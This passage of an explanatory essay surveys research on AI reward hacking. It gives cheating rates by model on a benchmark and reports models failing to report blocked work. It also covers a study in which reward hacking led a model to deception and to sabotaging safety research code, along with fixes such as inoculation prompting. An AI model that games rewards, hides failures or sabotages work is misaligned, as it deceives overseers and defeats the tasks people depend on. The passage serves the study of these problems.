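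| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but imprecision can't explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8%. It also seems unlikely that Gemini 3.8 Flash knows so much less than Gemini 4 Neon about whether one team may delete another's files. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation, though a weaker model may also cheat more because it more often fails to solve the task honestly.

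Capability alone doesn't explain the pattern. In contrast to the SpecBench results, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among Claude models.

A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to harder ones. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can solve the task honestly. If so, the 0.8% rate is low partly because Gray Swan's tasks rarely forced GPT-6.2 Astra to choose between cheating and failing.

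The results of OpenAI's own tests of the model, published with its system card in November 2026, were also mixed. In simulated workplace tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two other tests, it was more likely to fail to report that something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding product greatly reduced these omissions. A model can apparently improve at following rules without a similar improvement in reporting its failures.

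### Can training teach a model to care about the intention?

The experiments with prompts suggest that models often have information about what people want but act on something else. Giving them more information may therefore not be enough, so developers have also tried to change the models' goals.

METR doubts that penalising every detected cheat would be enough, because this would also reward cheats that are harder to detect. It prefers to fix the scoring function whenever someone finds an exploit. Making exploits harder works for known cases. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes to the test environment reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering task success. But someone has to write these fixes by hand, and they protect only the environments to which they are applied.

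Anthropic has tried to explain the intended goal to its models. In January 2026 it published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. An earlier version listed separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for a few matters where mistakes would be especially serious. Where the text is unclear, Claude is supposed to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, using the stated reasons and its understanding of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. Anthropic expects parts of the document to look mistaken in hindsight.

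This is close to Armstrong's proposal that designers write their uncertainty about U into the objective. The constitution is a proxy written in prose, and its explanations help the model estimate where the wording differs from what Anthropic intended. Anthropic doesn't rely entirely on that estimate. It also asks Claude to generally give priority to not undermining human oversight when its aims conflict, because Claude's values may be flawed in ways it can't see.

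A model could learn to recite such a document without acting on it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic examined which kinds of training affect how older Claude models behave in unfamiliar situations. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test with fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

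This last result is another case of Goodhart's law, with the alignment test as the proxy. It also fits TurnTrout's account of reward, because training on the test's cases can strengthen habits that work only on those cases, while explaining to someone else why an action is wrong exercises reasoning that applies much more widely.

The success was limited to particular tests. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in a December 2026 update on its interpretability team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Other evidence from after the constitution supports his view. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as finding a known answer rather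 than working one out.

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The model still earns reward for the same exploits, but it is no longer defying anyone by using them. Developers hope this will keep it from learning more generally to ignore what people want.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about possible exploits and then trained it on real coding environments where those exploits worked. The model learned to use them, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, it became more deceptive, and in about 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for a safety research project. Ordinary training on human feedback restored good behaviour in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks.

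Changing one line of the instructions during training to present the exploits as acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still exploited the reward more than 99% of the time in training. Both versions therefore knew about the same exploits and used them to earn the same rewards. The main difference was whether using them went against what people had asked for, and this strongly affected how the model behaved elsewhere.

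Inoculation prompting does not narrow the gap between V and U on the original tasks, because the model still learns to exploit them. Rogero describes the method as poorly understood and reports that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other safeguards. Dubiński and colleagues later found that such interventions can hide the misbehaviour rather than remove it, so it returns when something in a new task resembles the training.
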